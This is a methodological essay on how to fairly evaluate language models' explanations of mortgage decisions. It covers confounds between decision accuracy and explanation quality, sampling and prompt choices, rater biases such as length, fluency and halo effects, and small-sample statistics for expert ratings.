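All this matters less if raters can judge an explanation independently of the decision, but the evidence that they can is mixed. Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, had 136 people judge explanations of an AI's answers to reading questions. Half the answers were wrong, and people found the explanations of right answers more helpful and of higher quality. *Towards Fair and Explainable AI using a Human-Centered AI Approach* (2023) also found that ratings differed significantly with the model's correctness. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) found no significant difference, though its ratings varied so much that it could have missed one.

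González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021), in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, found that controlling for what people already believed changed which explanation methods performed best.

Some of the lower scores for explanations of wrong answers are deserved. In *Diagnostic reasoning prompts reveal the potential for large language model interpretability*, Savage, Nayak and colleagues (2024) checked 100 of GPT-4's rationales for medical diagnoses and found false logic in 65% of the rationales for wrong answers and 18% of those for right ones. A model that makes better decisions will therefore often write better-reasoned explanations, and an analysis that removes everything related to the decision would remove some real improvement in the explanations. This link doesn't always hold, though, as *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) reports that clinical models' explanations were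 often less faithful when the answer was correct.

Explanations also affect how people judge decisions. In *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024), 85 doctors and medical students read chest X-rays with what they believed were four different AI models. All four used the same image classifier and were equally accurate, but participants thought the version with heat maps was on average 17% less accurate than the version with written explanations. A well-written explanation of a mortgage decision could similarly raise the decision's appropriateness score without changing the decision.

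### Holding the decision constant

The simplest solution is to compare the models only on files where they make the same decision. In the mortgage study, this would leave between 47% and 78% of the test files, or roughly 14 to 23 of the 30 comparisons if the rated files were typical. Cheng and colleagues could do this with the ratings they already have. But two models tend to agree on easy files, so the result might not hold for hard ones.

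Another solution is to give both models the same decision and ask each to explain it. Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues (2021), in *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations*, did this with GPT-3 and questions with known answers. In pilot studies they had found it hard not to mark down explanations of answers they disagreed with, so they had the model always explain the official answer and told raters to treat it as correct. They note that earlier researchers had avoided the problem by keeping only the questions the model got right, which may make explanations look better than they are.

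Fixing the decision has its own drawback, because the model may have to defend a decision it would not have made. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that raters accepted GPT-3's explanations about equally often whether or not GPT-3 could answer the question itself. The design therefore measures how well a model can argue for a given decision. This suits a lender whose decisions come from a separate credit model, as in the tests by Geng and colleagues, but not a lender that wants the model's own reasons.

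The last option is to keep the outputs as they are and rate the decision and the explanation separately. Each rater decides the case from the file, then scores the explanation and, last, the model's decision. Locking the earlier scores stops later information from changing them. In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, clinicians scored reasoning and actionability without knowing which method had produced a text, and those scores were locked before the clinicians saw the source analyses and scored faithfulness. Locking cannot hide a decision that is obvious from the explanation, so separate rating works best combined with one of the other two designs.

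### A four-cell design

A researcher can vary both the decision and the explanation to measure how much each affects experts' ratings. Suppose senior underwriters pick 40 files on which they agree about the right decision. The researcher has the tuned model and the baseline each explain that decision and, in a separate run, the opposite one, which gives four explanations per file.

Each rater sees one decision per file, with both models' explanations of it. Dana, one of the two invented loan officers, gets the right decision on files 1 to 20 and the wrong one on files 21 to 40, and Luis gets the reverse. At 11 minutes per pair, this takes each of them a little over seven hours. With six raters, each of the four cells has 120 scores. The averages for risk relevance might be:

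| Decision explained | Baseline | Tuned | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 3.8 | 4.2 | 0.4 |
| Wrong | 2.6 | 3.0 | 0.4 |

Here the tuned model's explanations are worth 0.4 points and a right decision is worth 1.2. In an ordinary study, where each model explains its own decisions, models as accurate as those in the mortgage study would differ by

0.4 + 0.218 × 1.2 ≈ 0.66

The developer would report a gain of 0.66 points, and about 40% of it would come from the decisions.

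The gap in ratings between a tuned model and its baseline may also depend on whether the AI's answer is right. Pafla and colleagues compared passages that people had highlighted as important with passages highlighted automatically by integrated gradients. Participants rated the human highlights as better only when the AI's answer was right. A study with many wrong answers could have missed this difference.

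A gap that appears only in the "wrong" row is harder to interpret. The tuned model's explanations may make mistakes sound reasonable, or they may include the fact that lets a loan officer see the mistake. Kayser and colleagues used a related design that crossed whether the AI's advice was right with how much correct information the explanation contained. They call a factually sound explanation of wrong advice "misleading" because it can persuade a clinician to accept the advice. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) recommends crossing these kinds of factors in future work, since the AI in its experiment was always right.

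The models' real mistakes may be more tempting than mistakes a researcher assigns. To use real ones, the researcher can take 20 files that both models got right and 20 that both got wrong. At most 15.5% of files can be in the second group, but the mortgage data has more than a million records. Files that both models get wrong are probably harder, so the rows can no longer be compared with each other, but the two models can still be compared within each row.

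Adding more factors quickly increases the number of participants a study needs. Sun crossed three explanation conditions with right or wrong advice and high or low certainty, which makes twelve combinations. Few studies could recruit enough loan professionals to cover all twelve.

### Sampling settings

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next word or part of a word. It gives each option i a score zᵢ and chooses it with a probability proportional to

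exp(zᵢ / T)

where T is the temperature. If two options have scores one point apart, the model picks the better one 73% of the time at a temperature of 1. As the temperature approaches 0, it picks the better one every time.

For the accuracy test, Cheng and colleagues ran the tuned model at temperature 0 and the baseline at temperature 1. They set the baseline to 1 to match GPT-5, which allowed no other temperature. They do not give the temperatures for the explanations the experts read. If they used the same settings, the experts compared the tuned model's most likely text with a random draw from the baseline.

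How a model chooses each word can make a big difference. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that all three raters accepted 46.3% of GPT-3's explanations when it always chose the most likely word, but only 25.1% when it sampled randomly. GPT-3 is a very old model, and the effect can go the other way. In *Training-Free Prompt Selection for Efficient Reinforcement Learning With Partial Rollouts* (2026), a version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 12 to 18 points worse on maths problems at a temperature of 0 (always choosing the most likely word) than at 0.6, because it got stuck repeating itself. For Qwen2.5-Math, the averages differed by less than 2 points.

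Using the same temperature for both models is therefore not always fair. It is better to run each model at the setting the lender would use, and to repeat part of the comparison at other settings. If the output is random, the researcher should generate several explanations per file and pick one at random to show the rater.

### Prompts, baselines and human-written explanations

The two models in the mortgage study received the same prompt, without worked examples. This favored the tuned model because it had already trained on 45,000 files with such prompts, and the baseline had no such training. Better instructions might have given the baseline part of the gain without any training.

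In *TT-XAI* (2025), three medical specialists rated explanations one model wrote from two prompts. Adding keywords to the patient's notes raised the average rating from 2.58 to 3.15. Most of the increase came from one specialist, whose average rose from 1.55 to 3.00, and another slightly preferred the prompt without keywords. Wiegreffe and colleagues saw a larger effect when they replaced crowdworkers' example explanations in GPT-3's prompt with their own. On one set of questions, raters preferred explanations from the new prompt 79.6% of the time and those from the old one 6.9%.

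Careful prompting can erase the apparent benefit of tuning. *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024) compared seven medical language models with the general models they came from, optimising the prompt for each model separately. With three worked examples in the prompt, the medical models were better in 12.1% of comparisons, worse in 38.2%, and statistically tied in the rest. *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, 2024) reached a similar conclusion with ten medical models. These studies scored answers to medical questions, not explanations, and most of the medical models had been trained on additional medical text rather than on a specific decision. Still, a tuning study should include a baseline with a good prompt that contains the rubric's definitions, the lender's guidelines and a few worked examples.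 The researcher should develop this prompt on files the experts will not rate.

The choice of baseline also affects how large a gain appears. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found that many reported gains in mathematical reasoning did not hold up against well-tuned baselines. In the mortgage study, the experts never saw explanations by GPT-5, which had supplied the tuned model's training examples.

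The most informative extra comparison would have been with the model after its first training stage, before reinforcement learning. At that point it matched the lender on 75.7% of files. If the experts had rated its explanations as highly as the final model's, the gain would have come from imitating GPT-5, which would have counted against the hypothesis that training for correct decisions improved the explanations.

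A human-written explanation for each file shows how much room for improvement is left. An average of 4.4 for risk relevance is close to human level if underwriters' own notes average 4.5, but well above it if they average 3.5. The writers must be competent and have enough time. Raters in the study by Wiegreffe and colleagues strongly preferred GPT-3 to one collection of human explanations (78.9% to 7.2%), many of which were ungrammatical. Against a better collection, the result was nearly even (45.7% to 44.5%).

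In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people working on law-school admission questions rated a language model's explanations as clearer than experts' explanations. The study also had a group who saw only the AI's prediction. A mortgage study could have a similar group score the decisions without explanations. Comparing their scores with those of raters who also see the explanations would show how much the explanation affects opinions of the decision.

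### Files, training targets and a registered plan

Researchers should draw the rated files at random from the test set, or state the rule they used. Kayser and colleagues picked 80 of 160 annotated cases so that the AI would be right 70% of the time and explanations of every quality would appear. Deliberate selection is fine if readers know about it and the analysis accounts for it.

Another problem arises when the rubric measures what the training rewarded. The mortgage model was rewarded for matching the lender's decision, and the decision appropriateness rating partly scores the decision itself, so a gain in that rating mostly confirms that the training worked. The same concern applies to the consumer study, where the training rewarded readable and polite messages and participants rated clarity and politeness. But satisfaction and actionability rose more than either of these, so the match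 with the reward cannot be the main reason for the gains. The best protection is to include dimensions that the training did not target and to report them separately.

Training can also have unintended effects. After the training for correct decisions, the applicant messages were harder to read, rising from a US school grade of 6.9 to 9.4, and had about a quarter fewer polite phrases. The third stage reversed both changes, but the officer messages came from the model before that stage. Two models that make identical decisions may therefore still write in different styles, which can influence raters.

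Removing one difference can introduce another. *TRIAGE* (2026), which describes a system that predicts and explains medical risks, truncated a baseline's explanations to the length of the system's own before two clinicians rated them. This prevents raters from favoring the longer text for its length, but it can also remove the baseline's conclusion. Asking both models to write to the same limit is safer.

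Most of these choices give a developer some freedom to favour the tuned model, even unintentionally. Registering a plan before collecting ratings, as Kayser and colleagues did, removes much of that freedom. For a mortgage study, the plan should state how the files will be drawn, the prompts and temperatures for both models, which dimension is the main result, and how the analysis will treat files on which the models disagree.

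### Which question each design answers

A good reply to all this is that users receive the decision and the explanation together. Cheng and colleagues write that an elegant explanation is useless if the prediction is wrong, and *TRIAGE* argues that a rationale has limited clinical use when it comes with a weaker prediction. A lender choosing between two complete systems should compare them with each model explaining its own decisions.

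This justifies the claim that professionals prefer the tuned system, but not the claim that it explains decisions better. Lenders can also measure the accuracy of decisions much more cheaply by checking thousands of past files, without paying raters. Gradient boosting, a conventional method, matched lenders' decisions on 88.1% of the test files, more than the tuned model did. A lender could therefore use it for the decisions and a language model for the explanations, and would then need to know which language model explains a given decision best.

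| Question | Comparison |
|---|---|
| Which complete system do professionals prefer? | Each model explains its own decisions on randomly drawn files |
| Which explains better when both decide alike? | Only files with matching decisions |
| Which argues better for a given decision? | Both models explain the same fixed decision |
| How much of the gain comes from the decisions? | Four cells: right or wrong decision, tuned or baseline explanation |
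| Was tuning necessary? | Tuned model against a well-prompted baseline |
| Which training stage helped? | Final model against the model after the first stage |
| How close are the explanations to a professional's? | Tuned model against explanations by underwriters |

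## Biases in how raters judge explanations

A rater bias is a tendency to raise or lower a score because of something the rubric dimension isn't meant to measure. For example, two explanations can support the same decision with the same facts and still get different scores because one is longer, sounds more certain or reads like the output of the model that is usually right. Unlike severity, a bias can favour the same model in every pair, and adding raters doesn't reduce it if they all share it.

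Most experiments on these biases used essays, medical answers or legal documents, not explanations of decisions, so their numbers are only a rough guide to how loan officers would behave.

### Length and formatting

Raters may favour a longer text because it has more room for the fact they hope to find, and because a busy reader may take its length as a sign of care. In the best test with professionals, *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), one language model wrote documents for 30 legal tasks from prompts that asked for intermediate, good or excellent work. Practising attorneys compared pairs of documents and chose the one whose prompt asked for better work 66.9% of the time, but that document was also longer in 99.3% of comparisons.

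To see how much length mattered, Yang and colleagues had 12 of the attorneys return for 300 comparisons based on pairs they had already judged. The excellent document stayed the same. The researchers replaced its rival with a new version from the weaker prompt, longer than the excellent document by about as much as the old version had been shorter. The attorneys had chosen the excellent document 70.3% of the time, and now chose it 43.7% of the time. If being longer helps as much as being shorter hurts, and nothing else changed, then

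before = 50% + Q + L

after = 50% + Q − L

where L is the effect of length and Q is the effect of everything else. L comes to 13.3 points and Q to 7.0, so length accounts for about two-thirds of the original preference above 50%. The 95% interval is wide, from 44% to 94%.

L is not purely a measure of bias, because a model told to write much more may also add useful analysis, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. But the size of the length gap hardly mattered in the original comparisons. The attorneys chose the better-prompted document in 64.0% of the pairs with the smallest gaps and 65.7% of those with the largest, which suggests that they partly used length as a shortcut.

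A rubric may weaken raters' tendency to favour long documents. When attorneys in the same study scored documents one at a time against specific criteria, the better-prompted document scored higher in only 54.2% of comparisons, so their scores barely favoured long documents. The researchers interpret this as a failure of the rubrics to detect the intended differences in quality. Both interpretations could be partly right.

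*MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,571 preferences from clinicians who put their own questions to two language models at a time. The preferred answers had a median length of 4,386 characters, compared with 3,804 for the others. The researchers used a statistical model to predict the choices from each language model's general quality and from differences in length, headings, lists, bold text and citations. Lists and bold text were significant predictors, but length was not. Long answers probably contain more lists and bold text, so the statistical model may not have separated the effects of length and formatting well. Adjusting for style barely changed the ratings of the 12 language models (correlation 0.96).

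This kind of adjustment needs hundreds of comparisons. With thirty, it is better to give both models the same length limit and plain format from the start. A researcher can also check whether raters chose the longer text more often. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) did this with 500 comparisons of short stories and found no significant preference for length. With only thirty, a non-significant result would mean very little. An equivalence test is more informative because it shows whether the data rule out an effect above a stated size. In *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), three computer science graduates compared answers that were identical except for an added style marker, and the test ruled out a shift of more than 0.3 points on a five-point scale.

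### Fluency and confident tone

Readers have few reasons to stop and check smooth, confident text. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo reported in 2023 that raters noticed fewer factual errors when a model's text sounded assertive. In 2024, Wen and colleagues found that training a model on human approval made people more likely to accept its wrong answers but did not make it better at the tasks. Both studies used models that are now old.

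*Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, October 2025) tested whether an argument written by a model changes how plausible people find an answer. The study used 100 commonsense questions, half of them about social situations, each with one right and one wrong answer. GPT-4o wrote one argument for and one against each answer. People recruited online rated each answer from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely) after reading one or both arguments. The researchers compared these 3,000 ratings with earlier ratings of the same answers shown without arguments.

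| Answer | Argument shown | Change, social questions | Change, general questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | For | −0.26 | −0.44 |
| Right | Against | −1.39 | −1.08 |
| Right | Both | −0.75 | −0.65 |
| Wrong | For | +0.47 | +0.45 |
| Wrong | Against | −0.49 | −0.45 |
| Wrong | Both | +0.05 | −0.17 |

The rows with arguments in favour are the most relevant to rating explanations, because a model normally defends its decision whether it is right or wrong. These arguments made right and wrong answers harder to tell apart. Without arguments, right answers to the social questions scored about 1.8 points higher than wrong ones. When every answer came with an argument in its favour, the gap was only 1.0. On the general questions, it fell from 1.9 to about 1.05. Showing arguments both for and against each answer brought the gap back only to 1.5 on the general questions and did not help on the social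 ones.

The fall in ratings for right answers is surprising. Palta and colleagues suggest that defending something obvious makes people doubt that it is so obvious. Alternatively, the new participants may have used the ends of the scale less than the earlier ones, but that could not explain why wrong answers to the social questions averaged 2.81 with an argument for them and 1.85 with one against.

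The participants were not professionals, and they rated answers rather than explanations, with nothing to check the arguments against. A loan officer with the file open can check whether the debt ratio is 55%, so the effect on professionals may be smaller. A sensible precaution is to have raters check every figure and claim against the file before scoring, though this still needs testing.

### Order of presentation

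An average explanation can look good after a terrible one, and raters get tired. *Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects* has a useful design for measuring these effects in clinical examiners. Different examiners scored the same videos at different points in an exam, some after weak students and others after strong ones. A researcher could similarly show the same few explanations early to some loan officers and late to others.

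The standard remedy is to randomise the order, as Cheng and colleagues did. This stops the order from systematically favouring one model, but a small study can still end up unbalanced. If a coin toss decides the order of each of 30 pairs, there is a 10% chance that one of the two models comes first at least 20 times. Suppose the tuned model comes first 20 times and raters choose the first text 60% of the time, regardless of content. They would then choose the tuned model in 53% of comparisons instead of 50%. An imbalance of this size could not explain the mortgage study's 80%, but it is easy to avoid by putting each model first in exactly five of every rater's ten pairs.

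### The halo effect and choosing a winner first

The halo effect occurs when an overall impression, or one striking quality, affects a rater's scores on separate dimensions. *The sights and insights of examiners in objective structured clinical examinations* gives the example of an examiner who lets a student's communication skills influence the marks for everything else, which makes the scores for different skills too similar.

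Jansen and colleagues showed this effect in 51 trainee teachers who rated four English essays by second-language learners. The researchers varied the number of spelling mistakes, and more mistakes lowered the scores for almost every quality of the text, not only spelling. In a second study, they told participants about this error beforehand, and the bias became smaller. This is one of the few remedies with direct evidence, and a lender can apply it by adding a sentence to the instructions. However, the experiment involved trainees, and experienced professionals might respond differently.

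High agreement between raters doesn't rule out halo effects. The review *Rater Behavior as an Enactment Condition in Nursing Performance Appraisal* describes a study of ten nursing homes in which independent raters agreed well but still showed halo effects and leniency. If the same fluent paragraph impresses every loan officer, they will all raise the same scores.

In the mortgage study, the professionals chose a winner before they scored the dimensions. This order could strengthen the halo effect, because someone who has just picked a winner has a reason to score it higher on every dimension.

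Scoring first might not help much, because raters start to take sides while they are still reading. Nurek and Kostopoulou (2016), in *What You Find Depends on How You Measure It*, define this predecisional information distortion as evaluating new information in a way that favours the leading option. Russo, Medvec and Meloy (1996), in *The distortion of information during decisions*, found more distortion before a decision than after it. *Predecisional Distortion of Information by Auditors and Salespersons* found substantial distortion in both professions, though less among auditors. Making participants accountable for their decisions reduced the distortion somewhat among salespeople but not among auditors, so telling raters that a supervisor will check their scores probably won't help a lender much.

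A better design is to have one group of professionals choose the winners and another score explanations one at a time, without seeing the competing explanation. Raters could also score all the files on one dimension before moving to the next dimension, which makes it harder to remember and repeat an earlier score. This takes longer because they have to return to each file.

The published averages show that the mortgage experts distinguished between at least some of the three dimensions, since they gave the baseline 3.4 for risk relevance and only 2.2 for decision appropriateness. But the averages would look much the same if the experts had added half a point on every dimension to whichever explanation they chose. Cheng and colleagues could check for this by counting how often the chosen explanation scored lower than the other one on at least one dimension.

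*Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of count for 5,168 comparisons by clinicians, who rated their preferred answer as less accurate in only 2.1% of cases and as more harmful in 4.0%. These low figures could reflect a strong halo effect, or simply that good answers tend to be good in most ways. To tell which, a researcher has to change one quality and keep the rest the same, as in the spelling experiment.

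### Agreement with the rater's own decision

A loan officer who would have approved a loan may look harder for faults in the model's explanation for denying it. *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning* reports three experiments on a related problem in physicians. Physicians who were more certain of their first diagnosis asked for less information, evaluated new information with more bias and changed their minds less often. The researchers tried giving physicians a list of possible diagnoses early on, but found no significant benefit. They suspect that seeing the most likely diagnosis on the list reassured physicians who had already settled on it.

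Having raters decide each case before they read the explanations keeps a persuasive explanation from influencing their decision, but it may commit them to a view that then influences their scores. Researchers can measure this effect on borderline loan applications, where experienced underwriters accept either decision. Suppose Dana would approve half of these loans and deny the rest, Luis would do the opposite, and both score the same explanations. If each rates explanations that match their own decision 0.8 points higher than the other does, the difference can't come from the texts.

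The researcher can then report scores separately for raters who agree with the model and raters who disagree. A lender should probably care more about the scores from raters who disagree, since a good explanation should help a loan officer understand a decision they would not have made.

### Attitudes to AI authorship

Some people mark a text down because they think an AI wrote it. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) tested this with human and AI evaluators by swapping the labels "human-authored" and "AI-authored" on literary passages. On most criteria, evaluators favoured whichever passage had the human label. Judgements of clarity and coherence depended more on the text itself. Evaluators found a text by the French writer Raymond Queneau less coherent under either label, but were harsher when it was labelled AI-authored.

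In *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing* (2025), 204 people rated two texts, and their scores correlated with their beliefs about AI writing, particularly about its logic. This correlation does not show that the beliefs affected the scores. Both studies concern general writing, and loan officers may have different attitudes to AI in their own work.

In the mortgage study, AI models wrote both explanations, so a general dislike of AI would have lowered both scores and had little effect on the difference between them. This bias matters more when a study compares AI explanations with underwriters' notes. Leaving off the labels removes the most obvious cue, but the style may still reveal the author.

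Professionals can also start with too high an opinion of AI explanations. In *Is Explanation All You Need?*, Di Bonaventura, Siciliani and colleagues (2024) asked 15 AI researchers how useful and trustworthy they would find a system that explains why it classifies a post as abusive, compared with one that only gives the classification. The participants then spent up to an hour rating explanations from four language models and answered similar questions again. Their ratings fell by 47.78% for usefulness and 64.32% for trustworthiness.

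The direction of the change is believable, but the size of the second figure is doubtful. On a scale from 1 to 5, a 64% fall from an average of 4 would leave 1.4, so well over half the participants would have to give the lowest score. The paper reports that share as "above 30%". The study also had no control group, and its models were small and are now badly outdated. The participants were experts in AI, not in moderating posts.

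The survey does show that raters' expectations can change a lot within an hour. If a study begins with the real files, the first few scores may partly reflect raters' surprise. Calibrating with practice files should reduce this effect if those files are typical of the real ones. When asked what makes a good explanation, about 73% of the survey's participants said it should match human reasoning, and 20% said it should match the model's reasoning. An expert who wants explanations to match human reasoning may give one a high score mainly because it says what they would have said.

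### When blinding fails

Cheng and colleagues removed the models' names, but raters can still recognise a model by its style. After a few files, a loan officer may notice that the model with a particular style usually makes the right decision, and start trusting it before checking the next file, even without knowing which model was tuned.

Their own readability figures suggest that this could have been easy. Training for correct decisions made the messages to applicants harder to read (a mean school grade of 9.37 instead of 6.87) and also much more alike, with the standard deviation falling from 2.14 to 1.15. If the grades are roughly normal and independent, someone who guessed that the harder text in each pair came from the tuned model would be right with probability

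Φ((9.37 − 6.87) / √(2.14² + 1.15²)) ≈ 85%

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The professionals read messages written for loan officers, for which there are no published readability figures, so the real number could be higher or lower.

A blinding check takes a few minutes at the end of the study. The researcher shows each professional two labelled samples from each model, then ten new pairs, and asks which model wrote each text. Someone who guesses has about a 5% chance of getting eight or more pairs right. Both texts in a pair should give the same decision and be about equally good, so that raters can't sort them by quality.

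Raters who pass this test can recognise the models, but may not have favoured either. To check for favouritism, the researcher can compare each person's ratings of the first few files with their ratings of the last few. If one model's lead grows during the session, that suggests raters learned which model to trust. This comparison is weak with only ten files per person, so it is better to prevent recognition by putting both models' explanations into the same style or adding explanations from several other models.

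### Model graders have different biases

Evidence about model graders doesn't transfer to people, or vice versa. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five model graders pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and the other formatted in markdown, a simple markup for headings, lists and bold text. On a sample of 30 pairs, four of the five chose the formatted version between 73% and 97% of the time. Two human annotators chose it 57% of the time on average. With so few pairs, the annotators could have had no preference or a moderate one.

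Formatting may matter more to people than this check suggests. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested five features: length, list format, jargon, flattery and vagueness. Three people judged each of 100 pairs of responses per feature. Models strongly preferred lists, and people agreed with them more on lists than on any other feature. They agreed less on flattery. Model graders preferred the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, while people preferred it about half the time.

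Length also affects graders. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), medical answers that were twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average in one set of questions. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* asked two models for concise, normal and detailed answers to the same cases, found that scores rose with length, and used the slope to adjust other models' scores. But a detailed answer may also contain more correct medicine, so the adjustment can remove some deserved credit as well as bias. Order had almost no effect on the graders in Soumik's study.

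In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 14 graders judge answers to questions about images. The graders rejected 42.4% of wrong answers when they saw no explanation, but only 29.7% when they saw an ordinary one. They also rejected fewer right answers (12.6%, down from 23.3%), so the explanations mostly made them more lenient, with no clear change in their ability to tell right from wrong. Explanations written to be persuasive misled the graders no more than ordinary ones did. Warning the graders, or having them solve the question first, helped only to a limited extent and inconsistently.

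### When a higher score is deserved

However, professionals may be right to prefer shorter or clearer text. A loan officer with forty files to review benefits from an explanation that takes ten seconds to read, and a list can make a missing figure easier to spot. A longer explanation may also be better because it includes another important fact.

Elhassan and colleagues compared how well clinicians' choices were predicted by their safety ratings (accuracy and harmlessness) and by "surface" features (length and rated clarity and completeness). On a measure of fit from 0 to 1, the surface features reached 0.588, the safety ratings 0.551, and both together 0.731. The researchers conclude that surface features slightly outweigh safety. But completeness also affects safety in medicine, where leaving out a warning can hurt someone. Adding the surface features to the safety ratings raised the fit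 by only 0.18, so the two groups overlap in much of what they predict.

They also report that the preferred answer was no safer than its rival in 46.0% of comparisons, including the 42.0% in which the two answers had the same harmlessness score. A clinician choosing between two equally safe answers has to use some other criterion.

Whether an influence is a bias depends on the dimension. Before collecting ratings, a researcher can list which scores each change to a text may affect:

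| Change to a mortgage explanation | May change | Should not change |
|---|---|---|
| Same reasons, as a list | Clarity | Risk relevance |
| More words, no new facts | Clarity | Risk relevance, completeness |
| "Clearly cannot afford" instead of "may not be able to afford" | Uncertainty | Risk relevance |
| Another main factor | Completeness | Politeness |
| A wrong debt ratio | Factual accuracy | Clarity |

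### Separating merit from bias

Researchers can test for a length preference most easily by comparing only explanations whose lengths differ by less than, say, 10%, or by looking separately at the files where the tuned model wrote the shorter text. Cheng and colleagues could do this with their existing thirty pairs. If raters prefer the tuned model's explanation just as often when it is shorter, length is unlikely to be the reason. However, matching removes only the difference in length, and the remaining pairs may be unusual.

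Restyled versions test a whole style at once. Bharadwaj and colleagues used a language model to rewrite an answer with more of one feature, such as jargon, and then to rewrite the result without it. They compared the two rewritten texts, so that both had been through the same process. For mortgages, the researcher would write each model's reasons in both models' styles, and two loan officers would check that the facts, reasons and degree of certainty stayed the same. Different raters would see the different versions. The averages for risk relevance might be:

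| Reasons from | Baseline's style | Tuned model's style |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| Tuned model | 4.0 | 4.4 |

A comparison of the kind that has been published would show a one-point gain, from 3.4 to 4.4. Here, 0.6 of that gain comes from better reasons and 0.4 from style. The 0.4 is bias when the rating is for risk relevance, but a similar gain in a clarity rating could reflect real merit.

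Researchers can plant errors to test whether raters notice when a polished explanation is wrong. A researcher takes 40 sound explanations and puts one error in each of 20, such as a debt ratio of 35% where the file has 55%, or a reason that the lender may not legally use. Ten of the faulty explanations and ten of the sound ones are written in a plain style, and the rest in a polished one. Every rater accepts or rejects each of the 40 explanations, but some raters get them with the styles swapped. Six raters make 60 judgements of faulty explanations in each style.

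The rejection rate for faulty explanations is not enough, because a rater who rejects everything would catch every error. Cai and colleagues used two measures from signal detection theory, which also work for people:

d′ = z(F) − z(S)

c = ½ × (z(F) + z(S))

F and S are the shares of faulty and sound explanations, respectively, that the rater rejects, and z converts a share into the matching point on a normal curve. A higher d′ means the rater is better at telling faulty explanations from sound ones, and a lower c means the rater accepts more explanations of both kinds.

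| Style | Faulty rejected | Sound rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 60% | 20% | 1.1 | −0.3 |
| Polished, raters more lenient | 40% | 9% | 1.1 | −0.8 |
| Polished, raters less able to tell | 40% | 20% | 0.6 | −0.5 |

The last two rows show alternative results for the polished style, and raters miss more errors in both. If raters have only become more lenient, a stricter threshold for acceptance may be enough, but if they have become worse at telling good explanations from bad ones, they probably need to check each claim against the file.

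Professionals who know that some explanations contain planted errors will read more carefully than usual, so the share they catch is a best case for ordinary work. Researchers can partly avoid this by planting errors in a few of the files and telling the raters only afterwards. Researchers should leave the files with planted errors out of the comparison between the two models.

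## Analysing ratings from a few experts

The tuned model can win by luck even if length, style and order favour neither model. The mortgage study's three experts chose the tuned model's explanation in 24 of 30 comparisons. If every choice were an independent coin toss, the probability of a result at least this lopsided in either direction would be 0.0014 (the two-sided p-value). If the choices were independent, the 95% interval for the tuned model's true share would be 63% to 90%, by Wilson's formula for proportions.

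### Choices that share a file

Loan officers' choices about the same file are not independent. If the baseline approves a hopeless loan and the tuned model denies it, nearly every officer will prefer the tuned model's explanation. The second and third officers' choices then add little evidence about how the models compare on other files.

The design effect measures how much evidence this overlap costs:

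design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of choices per file and ρ is the correlation between choices about the same file. Dividing the number of choices by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent choices. Cheng and colleagues don't say whether the three experts all read the same ten files. If they did, and ρ was 0.5, the design effect would be 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2, and the thirty choices would be equivalent to fifteen independent ones.

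| Assumption | Equivalent result | Two-sided p | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All thirty choices independent | 24 of 30 | 0.0014 | 63% to 90% |
| Same ten files, ρ = 0.5 | 12 of 15 | 0.035 | 55% to 93% |
| Same ten files, experts always agreed | 8 of 10 | 0.11 | 49% to 94% |

The best estimate is 80% in every row, but in the last row the data no longer rule out an even split.

Repeating measurements on the same cases can waste far more effort than this. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) tested feedback to coding models with 13 repetitions of each task, and its design effects ranged from 2.4 to 12.4. It concludes that its power to detect differences would increase with more tasks but not with more repetitions.

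This objection is much weaker against the consumer study, because its 536 comparisons came from 108 people. Even if we count each person's choices as a single choice, a 78% preference among 108 people would have a p-value below one in a million. This assumes that the participants read a reasonable number of different applications.

### Three raters and a profession

Choices by the same person are also related, because one loan officer may like the tuned model's style and another may not. This matters when a developer wants to claim that loan professionals in general prefer the tuned model, because the three experts are then a very small sample of the profession. Even if all three favoured the tuned model, a sign test that counts each person once would give a p-value of 0.25.

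A t-test on the three experts' totals uses more of the information, but its result depends on how the 24 choices were split among the experts, which is unpublished. The p-value is 0.035 if they chose the tuned model 9, 8 and 7 times, but 0.27 if they chose it 10, 10 and 4 times.

Steen and Markert (2021), in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, measured what happens when researchers ignore raters' individual preferences. They collected ratings of machine-written summaries, estimated how much raters differed, and simulated studies in which all the systems were equally good. A t-test should find a false difference in 5% of such studies. It did so in about 40% with three raters for 100 documents, and in about 8% with 60 raters.

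Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, found a similar problem using 350 conversations that 123 people had rated for safety. In one simulated comparison of two models, the p-value was 0.019 when they drew new raters for each conversation and 0.045 when they kept the same raters throughout.

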